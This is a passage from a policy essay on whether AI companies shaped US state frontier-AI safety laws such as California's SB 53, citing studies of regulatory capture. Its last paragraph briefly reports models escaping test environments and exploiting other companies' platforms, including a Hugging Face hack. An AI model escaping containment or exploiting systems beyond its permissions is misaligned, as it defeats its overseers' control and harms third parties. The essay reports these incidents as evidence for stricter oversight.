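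Failed requests and failed opposition are more informative. OpenAI asked California to accept the EU Code as a substitute, and California did not. NetChoice, CCIA and TechNet objected to the Illinois audits and lost, but the two best-known frontier developers were on the other side, which makes the defeat weaker evidence against capture. Illinois legislators may have acted on their own judgment or followed one part of the industry over another.

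CSIS's explanation is "coevolution," meaning that company policies and laws developed together because the same people worked on both. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, supported SB 1047 and then chaired a working group for the EU Code. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford co-wrote Newsom's expert report and was vice chair of another working group for the Code. Many of the same companies and advocacy groups took part in each process. The threshold of 10^26 operations used across the state laws came from President Biden's 2023 executive order.

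Company frameworks and government rules developed together, so it is difficult to say who copied whom, but regulatory capture is still possible. If companies are among the few participants in every forum where the rules are discussed, their preferences can shape the shared approach even without a traceable request.

John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank that generally favors free markets, sees this match between law and practice much more favorably. His comparison of the three state laws, AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. He credits the laws with holding developers to their safety commitments. If Bailey is right, lawmakers had a good reason to choose disclosure regardless of what companies wanted. But his argument doesn't explain why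 New York gave up its ban on releasing unsafe models, since the ban didn't prescribe any technical method.

### Research on how AI companies influence policy

Researchers have mostly studied how AI companies could influence policy, and less often whether particular requests changed particular laws. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts about what would count as regulatory capture. The paper uses the term for cases where industry turns regulation toward private rather than public welfare, so industry participation alone doesn't qualify. The experts worried mainly that regulation would be absent, weak, or too heavily tilted toward some goals over others.

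Fifteen of the 17 mentioned agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems and solutions lawmakers consider. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, and fewer mentioned influence through academic research or the media. To counter this influence, Wei and colleagues recommended more technical expertise in government, independent funding and stronger transparency requirements.

The early safety frameworks are probably best described as agenda-setting. By the time Wiener drafted SB 1047, Anthropic and others had already shown what a safety policy could look like, and most later bills started from a policy of that kind. No company needed to request this in a letter. But the 17 interviews record experts' views and cannot establish how often a channel of influence works.

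Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, looked for known methods of corporate influence in news coverage of large international AI events. They identified 27 patterns and compared the industry's methods to those of tobacco, drug and oil companies, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. The catalog is useful for recognizing tactics, but news reports are a poor basis for measuring whether those tactics succeed, because journalists are more likely to cover a company that appears to get its way than one that legislators ignore.

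The newest study, *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), found little support for the idea that public comments alone allow companies to capture regulators. It analyzed 2,664 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI to test whether companies overwhelm officials with technical material. Businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters in comments of the same length, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and law.

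Tran and colleagues studied what commenters cited, not whether agencies did what the commenters asked. They also looked only at federal agencies, which must collect and consider comments on proposed rules, whereas a governor can negotiate a New York chapter amendment in private. The study is therefore evidence against one mechanism, but it doesn't rule out influence through private lobbying. Tran and colleagues also repeat the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's warning, which applies to all of these episodes, that a rule matching what one group wants does not by itself establish capture.

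### Other reasons for the same requests

OpenAI was trying to limit the amount of regulation as well as the number of different sets of state rules. Matching laws are cheaper to follow, but a company that wanted only matching laws should be willing to accept stricter rules as well as looser ones to get them. OpenAI didn't ask California and New York to add Illinois's audits, and in Massachusetts it opposed evaluations that didn't conflict with any other state's law.

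Anthropic also argued that a law can stop competitors from disclosing less. This aim is hard to distinguish from raising rivals' costs, because the same rule does both. A competitor that published no model reports must now pay to prepare them. Salop and Scheffman's theory explains why Anthropic might profit from that, but it doesn't settle whether the public also benefits from the reports. If a company is willing to accept new burdens itself, that is some evidence of a wider motive. Anthropic's support for outside evaluators in Massachusetts is therefore stronger evidence of such a motive than its endorsement of SB 53.

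The governors also had their own motives. Newsom had vetoed one bill and promised to work on another, and he wanted California to lead without driving AI companies away. Hochul wanted New York to share a common benchmark with California, and her first proposal reportedly went further than New York's technology trade group had asked.

These motives are partly connected to lobbying. OpenAI's Chris Lehane said the governors' fear of losing business gave the company its influence. A governor might have that fear without hearing from OpenAI, but a company can strengthen it by threatening to leave or praising a friendlier state.

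### Whether SB 53 became harder to exceed

CSIS suggests that the final version of SB 53 may have had a "lock-in effect". Once California settled on a less controversial text, bills in New York and Massachusetts quickly moved in the same direction. New York is the better example, because the governor replaced a stricter bill with California's text. In Massachusetts, the Senate voted for outside evaluations that no state requires the month after CSIS's analysis ended, so any lock-in effect there didn't last in that chamber.

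Illinois had already gone further on audits. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* finds that the three laws together move US regulation toward something comparable to the EU's AI Act. Legislatures can therefore add to a shared text. The next one does not have to debate the definition of a frontier model again, which leaves it more time to debate audits.

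The most direct challenge to SB 53's design has come from California. On 18 November 2026, Newsom released recommendations that he had ordered in September. Under them, the state would set baseline safety standards instead of leaving that to companies, and would require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The state could also order an emergency shutdown and limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor without human input. Newsom had recently signed SB 813, which creates a framework for independent verification organizations, and AB 1405, which creates a registry of AI auditors.

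The recommendations would remove the feature of SB 53 that suited developers best, their freedom to write their own standards. But they are not law, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027. The Legislature could also drop the strictest parts, as it did in 2025. Still, the proposals show that Newsom, who signed SB 53, did not treat it as the limit of what California should require.

SB 53's defenders always meant it as a first step. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, argues that premature rules can entrench ineffective policies, while waiting can leave people exposed to serious risks. A disclosure law is supposed to produce the evidence legislators need to write better rules. The report also warns that California's early choices, such as how detailed frameworks must be, will affect how the state manages risk for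 years. This is a small field, and since the report was finished, one author has joined Anthropic, another has joined the state office that receives incident reports, and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

The plan to learn from disclosure depends on companies disclosing the right information. Newsom's proposals followed dozens of incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on other companies' platforms. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the best known of these, the Hugging Face hack. If the companies involved had kept quiet about it, SB 53's narrow reporting duty would have left legislators without some of the best evidence for a stricter law, making one harder to pass.
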